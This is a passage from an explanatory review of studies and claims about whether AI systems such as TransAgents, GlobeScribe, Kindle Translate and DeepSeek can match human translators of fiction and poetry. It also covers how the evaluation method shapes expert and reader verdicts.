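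The formula gives good literal solutions almost no credit. The Dutch machine translation received its only kudos for translating "emptily" in "'Hooray,' said Wehling emptily" as *wezenloos* ("vacantly"). A kudos cancels one error point, so a solution that a reviewer considered exceptional counted about a fourteenth as much as an ordinary shift. The formula would also suit some translators better than others. Oeser calls himself a *Wortwörtlichkeitsfanatiker*, a fanatic for literalness, because staying close to the wording can reveal the author's style.

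The objection is right about the formula, but it does not overturn the main result of 2022. With the creative shifts removed, the human versions still had the fewest error points and the raw machine translations had by far the most. The reviewers' overall ratings of the three kinds of translation followed the same order. The reviewers were all literary translators, who may value creative shifts more than other people do. However, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers still prefer human translations too.

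The problem becomes serious when both translations are good. Shifts account for nearly nine tenths of the Catalan gap between human and post-edited work, because neither version had many errors. If a strong LLM and a skilled translator both made few mistakes, their scores would be little more than counts of how often each departed from the source, and prompting the LLM to depart more often might be enough for it to win. In a fairer version, reviewers would judge whether each shift works better than the literal alternative. The "rewards" in the rereading of WMT's Serbian translations worked much like this.

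### Fluency and faithfulness

The objection also assumes that a translation tends to lose some of the source's meaning when it moves away from the source's wording. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for this trade-off in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels, translated into English from 16 languages. The translations came from people, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open LLM.

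They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembled that of novels first written in English. They replaced each word with its grammatical category, such as "past-tense verb", and trained a program to distinguish translated paragraphs from original ones. The program was correct 76% of the time. A paragraph's fluency score is 1 minus the program's estimate of the probability that it is a translation. For faithfulness they used COMET-KIWI, an automatic metric that estimates a translation's quality from the source text, without a human reference translation.

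Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures. After the researchers corrected for length, the correlation between fluency and faithfulness was −0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was also −0.08 for the human translations alone, −0.05 for Google Translate and 0.01 for TranslateGemma. With so many paragraphs, even a weak relationship is statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.08 means that one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Translators can evidently write English that resembles original prose without losing much faithfulness, at least as these programs measure it.

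Human translations also passed the midpoint of the fluency scale more often, in 27.5% of paragraphs compared with 21.4% for Google Translate and 15.3% for TranslateGemma. Their age may partly explain this. The original English novels date from 1800 to 1930, and some of the human translations probably come from the same period or imitate its style, while the machines write modern English.

Even the small trade-off may come from the metric. Griebel and Underwood note that COMET-KIWI may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source. Oeser's 1998 translation renders Fitzgerald's "He was a relief from younger men" as *Nach all den jüngeren Männern war er eine Wohltat*, which moves the younger men to the front but keeps the sense. If a metric scored sentences like this lower because of their word order, the correlation would be negative even where the translation lost none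 of the meaning.

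## Who has claimed parity for novels, and what do those claims rest on?

Researchers, companies and readers have said that AI can translate fiction as well as a person. The researchers' claim is the easiest to check because they described their experiment in detail.

### A translation company staffed by language models

*(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents TransAgents, a system that imitates a translation company, with one LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, playing every member of staff. The model also wrote 30 profiles for each role. One describes a senior editor, "Sofia Chang", as a 47-year-old Canadian perfectionist who plays chess and paints in watercolour.

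The system translates a book in three stages:

1. A "CEO" chooses a senior editor, and together they pick the rest of the team. The CEO sometimes chose an editor who lacked the right languages, so another agent prompts it to reconsider.
2. A junior editor lists the important terms in each chapter and the senior editor strikes out the generic ones, until the list stops changing. The result is a glossary, which joins a summary of the book and notes on its tone, style and intended readers.
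3. A translator drafts each chapter, a localisation specialist adapts it for English readers, and a proofreader corrects it. At these steps one agent does the work, a second criticises it, and a third decides whether it needs another round.

The test material was 240 chapters of Chinese web novels, which are serials published online. The chapters averaged about 1,400 words in English. TransAgents cost about $500, whereas Wu and colleagues estimated that human translators, at 12 cents a word, would have charged about $40,000 for all the chapters.

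To compare the results, the researchers cut the chapters into passages of roughly 150 words and recruited readers in the United States through SurveyMonkey, an online survey company. The readers saw two English versions of each passage and said which writing style they preferred. They read the passages of a chapter in order but never saw the Chinese original. At least five answers per pair passed the quality checks, and the majority decided the winner. A version of GPT-4 also compared the versions, with access to the Chinese text.

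The table shows how often each kind of judge preferred TransAgents to the human reference.

| Genre | Readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.1% | 66.2% |
| Video games | 67.7% | 88.7% |
| Fantasy romance | 66.7% | 61.1% |
| Eastern fantasy | 63.6% | 59.1% |
| Fantasy | 63.6% | 83.0% |
| Sci-fi romance | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| Contemporary romance | 42.9% | 54.5% |
| Horror and thriller | 40.0% | 62.0% |
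| Science fiction | 37.0% | 53.3% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that TransAgents "can generate superior translations compared with the human translators". The readers' overall result, 52.1%, is too close to even to support that. The genre percentages suggest that they judged about 250 passages, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 58%. The readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.17. The researchers discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds, but a careless reader could easily pass that check, because reading two 150-word passages in 20 seconds means reading 900 words a minute.

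GPT-4's preference is stronger, but it was judging the output of another version of GPT-4 and may have favoured familiar wording. Its preference also depended on the agents' profiles. GPT-4 preferred their translation to the human one only 48.2% of the time when the agents had no assigned roles, 59.6% when they had job titles, and 66.2% when they had full profiles, which included hobbies.

### Missing text and a weak human translation

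TransAgents scored 25.0 on d-BLEU, the lowest of nine systems, while GPT-4 Turbo working alone scored 47.8. d-BLEU is a whole-document version of BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation. The low score doesn't prove that the translation was bad. When Wu and colleagues reworded a human reference from another test, its BLEU score against the original wording fell from 100 to 12.5, although the two versions' scores were equal on a metric that compares translations with the source.

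But omissions also reduce the overlap, and TransAgents left text out. In one scene, a boy asks a doctor to save his parents. A man called Jason picks the boy up, offers to adopt him and argues with the doctor about whose Chinese is worse. The TransAgents version omits Jason and is about a quarter as long as the human one. The researchers admit that both TransAgents and GPT-4 had significant problems with omissions, which could weaken the characters or change a scene's emotional effect. Readers who saw only the English could not have known that anything was missing, and some may have preferred the shorter version because it moved faster.

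Two professional translators, who did see the Chinese, read one chapter in three anonymous versions, and both thought TransAgents' was the most expressive. Translator A noticed omissions but felt they made the text more concise. Translator B praised its "ample additions and expansions", though some authors would not welcome them. In a separate test on short passages, TransAgents freely translated "Adapt the old, accommodate the new to solve issue" as a Chinese sentence meaning that inheritance and innovation are equally important for meeting contemporary challenges.

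Translator A also suspected that the human version relied on machine translation, and ranked it below GPT-4's. One line in the human version reads "I am the Guild Leader of the Star Moon Mercenaries, Carter", which keeps the Chinese order of title before name. TransAgents put the name first. The human translation was therefore probably not a very demanding standard, and the experiment is better evidence that TransAgents could compete with a routine translation of a web serial than that it had surpassed human translators in general. The underlying model dates from 2023, so current systems may omit less, but a new test would still need a stronger human translation and judges who read the source.

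### What the companies claim

GlobeScribe, based in Cambridge, England, sells AI translations of fiction for $100 per book per language. MultiLingual's *GlobeScribe Soft Launches AI-Powered Book Translation Platform for Authors and Publishers* put the cost of a human translation at $7,000 to $17,500 per novel and said that GlobeScribe delivered within 24 hours, often in under two hours. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the company had processed several hundred translations by October 2025. Publishers reportedly reacted with enthusiasm, but mostly in private.

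GlobeScribe bases its claim of parity on blind tests in which native speakers compared its output with professional translations. According to MultiLingual's *GlobeScribe AI Translation Service for Fiction Sparks Debate Among Translators*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, the company concluded that readers often couldn't tell the difference. It is unclear whether GlobeScribe has released any data from these tests. Checking the claim would require knowing at least how many readers took part, which books and human translations they read, and how often they couldn't tell the difference.

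Even a well-run test of this kind would not show that the two translations are equally good, because people may fail to identify the machine's version and still enjoy the human one more. LAIT's *A Reader Study of Literary AI Translation*, a controlled blind study, found that readers preferred the human translation overall.

GlobeScribe's founders, Fred Freeman and Betsy Reavley, do not claim parity for every kind of book. The American Translators Association's *AI Translation Service Launched for Fiction Writers and Publishers* (2025) reports their view that skilled human translators will still be needed, "especially for highly literary or complex texts". The company has concentrated on genres such as crime, thrillers and romance. In *How AI Is Unlocking the Next Chapter for Global Fiction*, Freeman also makes an argument that doesn't depend on parity, which is that making more stories available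 will help readers discover new voices and genres. If nobody was going to pay for a human translation of a book, its author may reasonably care more about whether the AI version is readable than whether a professional would have done better.

Amazon makes a weaker claim for a much larger service. It launched Kindle Translate in November 2025 for self-publishing e-book authors. The service is free and now translates between English and five other European languages. In its announcement, updated in June 2026, Amazon (2025) said that thousands of authors had used the service and that customers had read millions of pages and rated the translations four stars or more on average. It did not say that the translations were as good as a human translator's.

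The star ratings are weak evidence on that question. Readers rate a whole book, including its plot and characters, and usually have no other translation to compare it with. Amazon had also labelled the books as AI translations, so people who dislike the idea probably stayed away.

On its help page *Kindle Translate Quality*, Amazon promises "the high standards customers have come to expect from Amazon". Translations must pass a seven-step check, which Amazon says covers fidelity, writing style and idiom, but in practice the decision depends on the number and type of errors. The listed checks cover mistranslations, idioms, names, additions and omissions, consistent terms, formal and informal address, characters' gender, grammar and spelling. They would catch an omission such as a missing "Jason", but none of them tests whether the prose has a voice. If a translation fails, Amazon tells the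 author that it couldn't meet its own standards "due to current technology limitations", and tries again when it improves the system.

Nobody has to read the translation before it goes on sale. An Amazon representative confirmed in Slator's *Kindle Translate How Amazon Wants to Create AI-Translated eBooks in 72 Hours* that AI does the checking, although language specialists helped to develop it. Authors can preview the translation, but many presumably chose the service because they can't write in the other language, and may not be able to read it either.

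### A new Murakami novel in three hours

The most popular claim of parity began with a fan's translation of Haruki Murakami's novel *Kaho*, which went on sale in Japan on July 3, 2026. By 1 p.m. Beijing time that day, a Chinese student who goes by the name Pingming and cannot read Japanese had a complete Chinese version. He used the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the translation took three hours and cost 13 yuan, or about two dollars, according to *AI时代第一批“失业者”*, a report on translators losing work to AI (陈, 张 and 徐, 2026).

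Pingming had spent the previous two weeks building a tool that works somewhat like TransAgents. The model first reads the whole book and writes a guide to its structure, characters and style. It then translates the book in sections, adding names and forms of address to a database after each one and consulting it before starting the next. Without this step, Pingming said, the model would use plain "Kaho" where the Japanese distinguishes something like "Miss Kaho" from "little Kaho", and readers would miss changes in how close the characters are. Finally, the model and other translation engines check the translation. A second version a few days later improved the honorifics and nicknames.

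紫牛新闻's *AI成了第一位译者？* (2026) reported that a full e-book was available for download by July 6. Chinese readers had waited 18 months for Murakami's previous novel. One reader on Douban, a Chinese review site, wrote that the AI had translated so well that human translators could be laid off. Others thought its translation was better than any human version. Some supporters already disliked human translators, whom they accused of rewriting books to suit their own taste.

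These readers enjoyed the book, and that matters, especially since Pingming had found a machine translation of Murakami's previous novel unreadable three years earlier. But they had no published Chinese translation to compare it with, and those who knew no Japanese couldn't check it against the original. They had also got a novel they wanted to read, immediately and for free.

Lin Shaohua, who has translated more than 40 of Murakami's books, was much less impressed. He told the *Beijing Daily* that he had read only the first few paragraphs and didn't think much of them (北京日报, *村上春树新作被AI翻译，翻译家林少华看了开头：“我看不上*, 2026). He had been more generous a few days earlier in an interview with the magazine *China Newsweek*, saying that the fragments he had seen were smoother than he expected (中国新闻周刊, *村上春树新作，3天就被AI译出，林少华有话要说*, 2026). But he also found errors of grammar and logic, and felt that the AI had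 translated the story without Murakami's tone.

His main example was the opening sentence, which in the AI's Chinese means roughly "Up to now, I have had date-like experiences with women of every description". Lin objected to *xingxing sese* ("of every description"), which is neutral but leans towards "all sorts of odd". He also thought *qijin weizhi* ("up to now") too stiff for a narrator who is just starting to talk. His own version, which he offered as a suggestion and not as a model, means something like "Before this, I had had meetings rather like dates with all kinds of women".

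Lin's criticism is specific and concerns the kind of difference that an error count can miss, but he was judging one sentence and has a stake in the outcome. He declined to say whether he might translate *Kaho* himself. His idea of Murakami's tone may also partly reflect his own style, since a Chinese editor told 紫牛新闻 that Lin's Murakami translations read differently from Shi Xiaowei's and that readers have their favourites. Lin conceded that AI's progress over the past year had puzzled him, and that it is generally hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote something.

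Lu Nanshan, who works in Japanese literary translation, was in a better position to judge because he had released a Chinese version of *Kaho* that took his team nearly 20 days. 陈 and colleagues report that he called the AI version stunning and almost completely faithful, but weaker in its handling of context and in literary quality. He also thought this novel suited AI because the plot is fairly simple and Murakami's prose is plain.

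Other translators praised AI in general. Ye Lixian told the *Beijing Daily* that models like DeepSeek already translate English better, on average, than many working translators in China, partly because they don't get tired or skip lines. But Ye still considers a well-trained translator better for complex literary books. While working on Julian Barnes's *Departure(s)*, Ye asked an AI for Chinese titles and liked none of them. Ye's own title, 《离·别》, splits the ordinary word for parting into its two characters, "leave" and "part", with a dot between them. The split makes the reader pause, as Barnes's bracketed "s" does, and hints at more than one departure. The poet and translator Dai Weina called AI translation very good, but with "a mediocre kind of excellence".

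### Which objections depend on quality?

Some objections to AI translation are predictions about quality that a good test could prove wrong. The Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi) warned in *Red Flag* that translating fiction needs expertise "far beyond what current AI can provide unaided". In the post that languagehat reproduced, Victoria Livingstone suspected that GlobeScribe would flatten style and nuance. Neither presented a comparison of GlobeScribe's translations with human ones. In a June 2026 essay quoted by 紫牛新闻, the Chinese editor and translator Lei Yun described AI drafts as fluent and logical but without a voice, rhythm or literary judgement. These warnings may be right, but they are no better documented than the praise on Douban.

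Other objections would stand even if machine translations were as good as human ones. *AI can translate words, but doesn't bear responsibility, experts say* (Lee, 2026) reports on a translators' summit in Seoul in August 2026, where panellists focused on responsibility rather than fluency. Lee Sang-bin, a professor of translation, argued that an AI feels no guilt about choosing a word and cannot take responsibility for the result. The novelist and translator Moon Ji-hyuk said the value of a human translation lies in the translator's ability to explain a choice and bear its consequences. The poet and translator Stine An warned against making translators answerable for machine text that they only correct.

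The legal problem with the Chinese *Kaho* is also separate from the quality of DeepSeek's translation. Chinese lawyers told 陈 and colleagues that translating a novel with AI for private reading is generally legal, but that posting the translation online without permission infringes the author's rights. A lawyer told 紫牛新闻 that the same applies to a fan's own translation.

Pay has more bearing on parity, because it can affect the human translations that machines are compared with. One Chinese technical translator said that clients now arrive with AI drafts, and that the rate had fallen from 400 to 100 yuan per thousand characters. Publishers also want to save money. According to 紫牛新闻, HarperCollins's French branch confirmed in January 2026 that it was reducing its use of human translators and considering AI, which the French association of literary translators strongly condemned. Translators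 who earn less per page may have less time to revise, which would lower the standard that machines have to meet.

A published translation credited to a person may also have started as an AI draft. The Chinese edition of Neil Shubin's popular science book *Ends of the Earth* came out in February 2026, and its translator writes in the preface that the book had two translators, "I and AI". The AI produced the rough version, and the translator's role was closer to a reviser's.

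## What do expert judges find when they compare translated fiction with its source?

Many of the readers who praised the AI version of *Kaho* could not compare it with the Japanese. A judge who reads both languages can tell when a translation omits a line, gives speech to the wrong character or loses a deliberate repetition. Since 2018, several research teams have asked such judges to assess machine translations of fiction, sometimes alongside published human translations. The judges usually preferred the published version, but the margin depended heavily on their training and on how the researchers asked the question.

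### From sentences to paragraphs

In *What Level of Quality can Neural Machine Translation Attain on Literary Text?*, Toral and Way (2018) trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on novels, then used both to translate twelve well-known English books into Catalan. For three of the books, two native Catalan speakers with a background in linguistics ranked the human translation and the two machine translations without knowing which was which. They compared ten passages of ten consecutive sentences from each book. The table shows how often they considered the machine-translated sentence as good as the human one.

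| Novel | Neural system | Phrase-based system |
|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| The seventh *Harry Potter* book | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 34.3% | 19.8% |

Toral and Way removed every case in which a judge had ranked the human translation below the machine's, so the test could not record a win for the machine. Most of these cases arose because software had paired the wrong sentences or because the human translation did not cover the whole source sentence. The researchers acknowledge that some of the low rankings were deserved, so the results slightly favour the human translators.

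The two novels with the higher figures also shared the most wording with the training data of all twelve novels. That data included six books by J. K. Rowling and four by J. D. Salinger, but only two by George Orwell. The neural system may therefore have done better on Rowling and Salinger partly because it had learned from translations of their other work.

Thai, Karpinska and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*, hired three literary translators, one each for French, German and Russian. Each compared two English versions of 50 paragraphs from older novels, one published and one by Google Translate, without being told that either was machine-translated. The translators chose the published version 84% of the time. Nearly half of the errors they identified came from translating too literally, and the next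 largest group came from ignoring context, which caused problems such as inconsistent pronouns.

Checking the source sometimes revealed faults in the published translation too. For one paragraph, three English-language writers and editors who saw only the translations all chose the published version because it flowed better. The translator, who could compare both with the Russian, chose Google's after noticing that the published version left out small details and turned a "European-educated chef" into a "trained European chef". For another paragraph, the English readers liked Google's plain modern wording, while the translator noticed a "bard" where the Russian had a lord.

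LLMs then made it practical to translate a whole paragraph at once. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (Karpinska and Iyyer, 2023) tested how much this helped by having translators compare machine translations of 180 paragraphs in 18 language pairs. The translators preferred the paragraph-level translations by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to the same model's sentence-by-sentence translations 71.1% of the time, and to Google Translate's 82.8% of the time.

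Across all the paragraphs, GPT-3.5 made 480 mistranslations when it translated each paragraph as a whole, compared with 622 when it translated sentence by sentence. Inconsistencies fell from 25 to 2. In one Russian passage, for example, a sentence refers to the wind as "he" because the Russian word for "wind" is masculine. Given only that sentence, GPT-3.5 wrote "But he didn't leave, he was here", as if the sentence were about a man. Given the whole paragraph, it used "it".

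Omissions, however, were more of a problem in the whole-paragraph versions. A translator working from French also complained that in both of GPT-3.5's versions "the original author's voice is lost". The comparison included no human translation, so these results show how the machine translations compare with each other, not how close they come to a published translation.

### The same translations, judged in different ways

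*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) included published translations and tested the judging itself. Nine machine systems translated 188 paragraphs from books ranging from Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to recent novels such as *Birnam Wood*, in four language pairs involving English, German and Chinese. The strongest systems were GPT-4o, Google Translate, DeepL and, for Chinese, the small open model Qwen 2.

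Four students, one for each language pair, judged the translations by three methods:

- **MQM.** They marked each error as minor or major.
- **Scalar rating.** They gave each translation a score from 0 to 6, with particular attention to its style and artistic quality.
- **Best–worst choice.** They looked at four or five versions of a paragraph together and picked the best and the worst. The versions were the published translation and those from the leading systems.

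Four professional translators also rated samples of the published versions and the leading machine versions on a scale, for three of the language pairs. Two were published literary translators, one of whom had translated more than 30 books. The other two had long experience of academic translation.

The table shows how often the published translation came out ahead of the leading machine versions.

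| Direction | Students, MQM | Students, scalar | Students, best–worst | Professionals, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| English to German | 35.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| German to Chinese | 30.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% | not tested |
| English to Chinese | 45.8% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 42.7% | 42.5% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

The professionals' average leaves out German to Chinese. Without that pair, the students' scalar average rises from 42.5% to 48.3%, still about half the professionals' figure.

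Despite the 42% result, the students gave the published translations the highest average score across all the paragraphs, 5.0 out of 6 compared with 4.6 for GPT-4o. For the 42% result, the published version appears to have counted as the winner only when it scored higher than every leading machine version, so a tie counted against it. Someone picking the best of four or five versions at random would choose the published one 20% to 25% of the time.

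### Why the method changes the verdict

Part of the explanation is that a scale allows ties. A student can give two translations 5 out of 6 even while thinking one is a little better. Best–worst choice forces a decision, so it records small preferences that the scale would miss.

MQM has a different problem, since it only takes points off for errors. The students found none in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, although Zhang and colleagues thought these still fell short of the published versions in wording or style. The students also penalised published translators for deliberate choices. Where *Wuthering Heights* has "crumbling griffins" carved over a door, one Chinese translator wrote "monsters", because griffins mean little to Chinese readers. One student marked this as an error. Another penalised a translator for replacing a German "Latin school", which has no Chinese equivalent, with an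 ordinary term for a senior secondary school.

The professionals, too, favoured the published version less often when they had to mark errors. They highlighted good and bad passages without using fixed categories, and the researchers subtracted the number of errors from the number of good solutions. By this measure, the published translation scored higher in 62.8% of cases on average, but in only 33.3% from English to German. The professionals' scalar ratings had favoured it 94.4% of the time. The translators told the researchers that counting errors is poorly suited to high-quality literary translation, because a translator may leave something out or shift the meaning slightly to improve the passage.

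Expertise also mattered, mostly in how the judges rated the machines. The professionals gave the published translations the same average as the students did, 5.0, but gave GPT-4o only 3.2. The students may not have noticed some of the flatness or awkwardness that the professionals disliked. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the professionals rated only the published versions and the leading systems, while the students rated ten or more versions of each paragraph, including some very poor ones. After reading several bad translations, a student may well have thought GPT-4o's deserved almost full marks.

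The two groups could agree on a bad translation. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, Gregor Samsa pokes his head out from under a *Kanapee*, an old-fashioned word for a sofa. DeepL translated the word as "canapé", which most English readers know as a party snack. Two students and a professional translator all gave the passage 2 out of 6.

### How far to trust the 94%

Zhang and colleagues considered a method adequate if it put the published translation first. That assumes the published translation is better, when a test of parity is supposed to determine whether it is. The 94% is good evidence of what these professionals preferred, but it cannot prove that they were right and the students wrong.

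The samples were also small. The students made their best–worst choices on 15 to 23 paragraphs per language pair, and in most pairs the professional rating came from a single translator. With so few judges, one person's taste can change the average a lot.

The judges may also have been able to guess which version was human. The three main machine versions were worded very similarly, with BLEU overlap scores of 44 to 53, while the published translations scored only 24 or 25 against each of them. A judge reading the four side by side could have noticed the odd one out, suspected it was the human translation, and favoured it because they expected human work to be better. But the different wording may itself have made the human translation better. The published translations followed the grammar of the source less closely than any of the machine versions did.

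Each LLM received only a short request to translate a literary text. More guidance might have improved the translations, though longer instructions did not help GPT-4o much. In a trial using best–worst choices, the basic request produced the best version more often than the worst, by 27 percentage points. When a long description of a professional literary translator's priorities was added, GPT-4o produced the worst version more often than the best, by 10 points.

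The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its successors are considerably stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models came closer to human literary translation than older ones, so the published translations' lead over today's systems may well be smaller.

### Revision improves the style more than the accuracy

If machine translations of fiction are too literal, an obvious remedy is to have the model revise its own draft. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested this on the literary texts from WMT's 2024 competition. In the approach that worked best, the model first translated the text in sections of up to about 2,000 words. It then revised the draft in short segments, up to four times, with the rest of the source and draft as context.

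Professional annotators assessed 16 sets of translations, made up of a first draft and three revised versions from each of four models. The sets covered seven language directions and more than a million words in all. The annotators marked errors using MQM and gave an overall score from 0 to 100. The table shows how the scores changed when the instruction was simply to improve the translation.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall score |
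|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

Accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models and improved for the fourth, whose first drafts had been the least accurate. The stronger models gained most in style and terminology. Their drafts already scored about 89 to 92 out of 100 for fluency, which left less room for improvement there.

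All four models scored lower overall when they researched the text and then drafted, refined and proofread a translation than they did with their ordinary first drafts. This is a reason to be cautious about systems that imitate a translation company, such as TransAgents, although TransAgents used different stages.

Tan and colleagues also looked at how the models revised their first drafts. A model's uncertainty about a word in the first draft was no better than chance at predicting whether the model would change it. The changes were spread through the text, whereas a human editor usually looks for weak spots and fixes them. DeepSeek-V3 typically replaced more than a quarter of the words.

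The researchers then measured how probable each version was under the same model. After revision, DeepSeek-V3's text was slightly more probable as target-language text but less probable as a translation of the source. Revision apparently moved the text towards wording that was more natural by the model's own measure, and weakened its connection with the original. That could be a real improvement when the writer's style is plain, but it might remove the strangeness from sentences that are deliberately strange.

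In a smaller test, professional translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first draft and final revision side by side, in passages of 200 to 300 words. They preferred the fluency of the revision in 76.5% of comparisons and that of the draft in 2.0%. They judged the revision more accurate in 50.0% of comparisons and the draft more accurate in 15.7%, a result that favours revision more than the error counts do.

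Nearly all of that advantage in accuracy came from Spanish, where the revised version won 37 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties. In German it won 14 of 27, about what chance would produce. Revision may have corrected more mistakes in Spanish. Smoother prose may also have seemed more accurate to translators when they compared whole passages instead of marking individual errors.

The study included no published translations, so it cannot show whether a revised machine translation would satisfy the professionals who gave GPT-4o 3.2 out of 6. It does suggest that revision helps with the kind of flat or literal writing they disliked, but often leaves mistakes in the first draft uncorrected.

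### Poems

A poem's form can carry as much weight as its meaning, and a translator often has to give up some of one to keep the other. Li Bai's *Quiet Night Thought*, one of the best-known Chinese poems, has four lines of five syllables each, and three of the lines rhyme. The first two mean roughly "Bright moonlight in front of the bed. I took it for frost on the ground." This keeps the image but has neither rhyme nor metre. An invented alternative has both:

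> The moonlight falls before my bed
> like frost across the floorboards spread.

A judge using MQM could mark "floorboards" as an addition and object that the speaker no longer mistakes the light for frost. The judge would find no errors in the unrhymed version, although it doesn't sound like a poem.

In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided error marking because, they argued, a translator's misunderstanding of a figurative or culturally specific text often affects the whole sentence, so judges would disagree about which words to mark. Instead, people with translation degrees scored each translation on a five-point scale. The material was in Chinese and English, and the translations came from ten systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They included 1,900 translations of lines of poetry and 1,950 of literary prose, far more than earlier work of this kind.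 One previous evaluation the researchers mention covered 100 translations of Chinese poems.

At least two annotators scored all ten translations of each source sentence. If their scores did not follow a similar pattern, the researchers sent the sentence back for another round, as they did with 22.2% of sentences. They discarded the few that still failed. This makes sense for their main purpose, which was to check whether automatic scores agree with people. But two good readers can reasonably disagree about whether a poem's rhythm or its exact image matters more, so removing the most disputed cases makes expert opinion look more settled than it is.

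The dataset also does not test human parity. For the Chinese poems, Tian and colleagues used professional translations as references for the automatic scores, but the annotators did not rate those translations against the machine versions. The annotators also judged short extracts, which makes it hard to assess anything that depends on the whole poem, such as a refrain or a last line that changes the meaning of the first.

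### Chapters and whole books

Expert judges have mostly worked with short extracts of novels too. Thai and colleagues used paragraphs of 130 to 180 words, and Zhang and colleagues used paragraphs that averaged between five and six sentences. Zhang and colleagues also tried a few longer samples but found them too demanding for the student judges. The reviewers of the Vonnegut translations read a complete story, but it was only about 2,500 words long.

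A passage from Sayaka Murata's *Convenience Store Woman* shows that a correct translation can depend on earlier paragraphs. The narrator describes her friend Miho, then says that she herself has to work the next day but tries to accept Miho's invitations. Japanese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and this passage does not state who has to work. GPT-3.5 made Miho the subject, so in its translation Miho tries to accept "Miho's invitations". GPT-4 also lost the narrator's voice. When Karpinska and Iyyer gave the two models the three preceding paragraphs as well, both translated the passage correctly.

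Over a whole novel, similar problems could arise with a nickname, a running joke or a character's habit of speech. According to *Building Large-Scale English—Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2026), WMT's 2023 literary translation task already showed how difficult it was to keep longer narratives coherent. Newer models can take in much more text, but they may still translate it in parts. At the section length that Tan and colleagues used, an 80,000-word novel would need about 40 sections.

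Testing on short extracts can overstate human translators' advantage in one respect and understate it in another. A published translator has read the whole book, while the machine in these tests received only a paragraph, so some of the human lead in the study by Zhang and colleagues may come from knowing the story. A current model could share that advantage if it received the full text. But a judge who sees one paragraph cannot reward a translator for keeping a character's voice consistent for 300 pages, or penalise a machine for losing it.

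### Books the model may already know

A model's training data may include both a famous novel and its published translations, a problem researchers call contamination. A model asked to translate a page of *Jane Eyre* into German might then reproduce parts of an existing translation instead of producing its own. Judges would credit the model with a human translator's solutions, and their ratings would provide little evidence of how well it would translate a new book.

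Even if a model was never trained on a translation of a classic, its training data may include summaries and essays that explain who the characters are and how the plot turns out. This information may help the model interpret an isolated paragraph correctly. A similar paragraph from an unknown novel could be much harder to interpret.

Karpinska and Iyyer tried to avoid the problem by choosing recent translations. Eleven of their 18 came out in 2022, after GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in June 2021. But five were published between 2017 and 2020, so the training data could have included them. One of these was the English version of *Convenience Store Woman*, though the model had evidently not memorized the page about Miho.

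Recent books have a drawback too, because their translators may have started from a machine's draft, as the Chinese translator of *Ends of the Earth* did. Zhang and colleagues value older translations because they predate the widespread use of machine translation.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the two risks by including both old and new books. Among works published after 2000, the human translations still ranked first and GPT-4o second by the students' MQM scores, as in the full set. The human lead therefore did not depend on the classics, though contamination may still have improved GPT-4o's scores on them.

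Contamination should generally help the machine. The novels that Thai and colleagues used were all old enough to be out of copyright, and the translators still strongly preferred the published versions. If Google Translate had learned from some of those translations, it would do worse on unfamiliar books, and the human lead would be larger. A tie or a machine win on a classic would be much harder to interpret, because contamination could explain it.

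Judges may also recognise the published translation of a classic. A literary translator who works into Chinese could easily know a published version of *Jane Eyre* and identify it in a supposedly blind test. That would tend to favour the human translation, unless the judge disliked it.

Old books remain common in tests because they are free to use and easy to find. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on English-to-Chinese translation, first with sentences from about 400 works in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and then with stories by O. Henry, who died in 1910. An LLM scored the translations because the researchers considered expert human judges "scarce and costly at scale".

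All 21 models scored higher on O. Henry's stories than on the other set. The stories may have been easier, since the researchers built the other set from sentences containing metaphors and similes. The models may also have been familiar with the stories, which have long been available in Chinese. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether difficulty or familiarity explains the gap.

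## What do readers prefer, and can they tell which version is human?

Most readers of a translated novel can't compare it with the original. They can only judge whether the sentences read smoothly, whether the characters seem real and whether they want to keep reading. These reactions are harder to measure than errors, and they have not always matched professional reviewers' opinions of the same translations.

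### Catalan and Dutch readers

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral began in 2020 by testing translations of the story "Murder in the Mall" on 88 Catalan readers, as they recall in *To be or not to be* (2024). A professional translation scored highest for engagement and translation quality, while a post-edited machine translation scored slightly higher for enjoyment. The differences between these two versions were not significant, but raw machine translation scored significantly lower than both. The researchers suspected that a story with more creative challenges would widen the gap between human and post-edited work, since the action in this one mattered more than the style.

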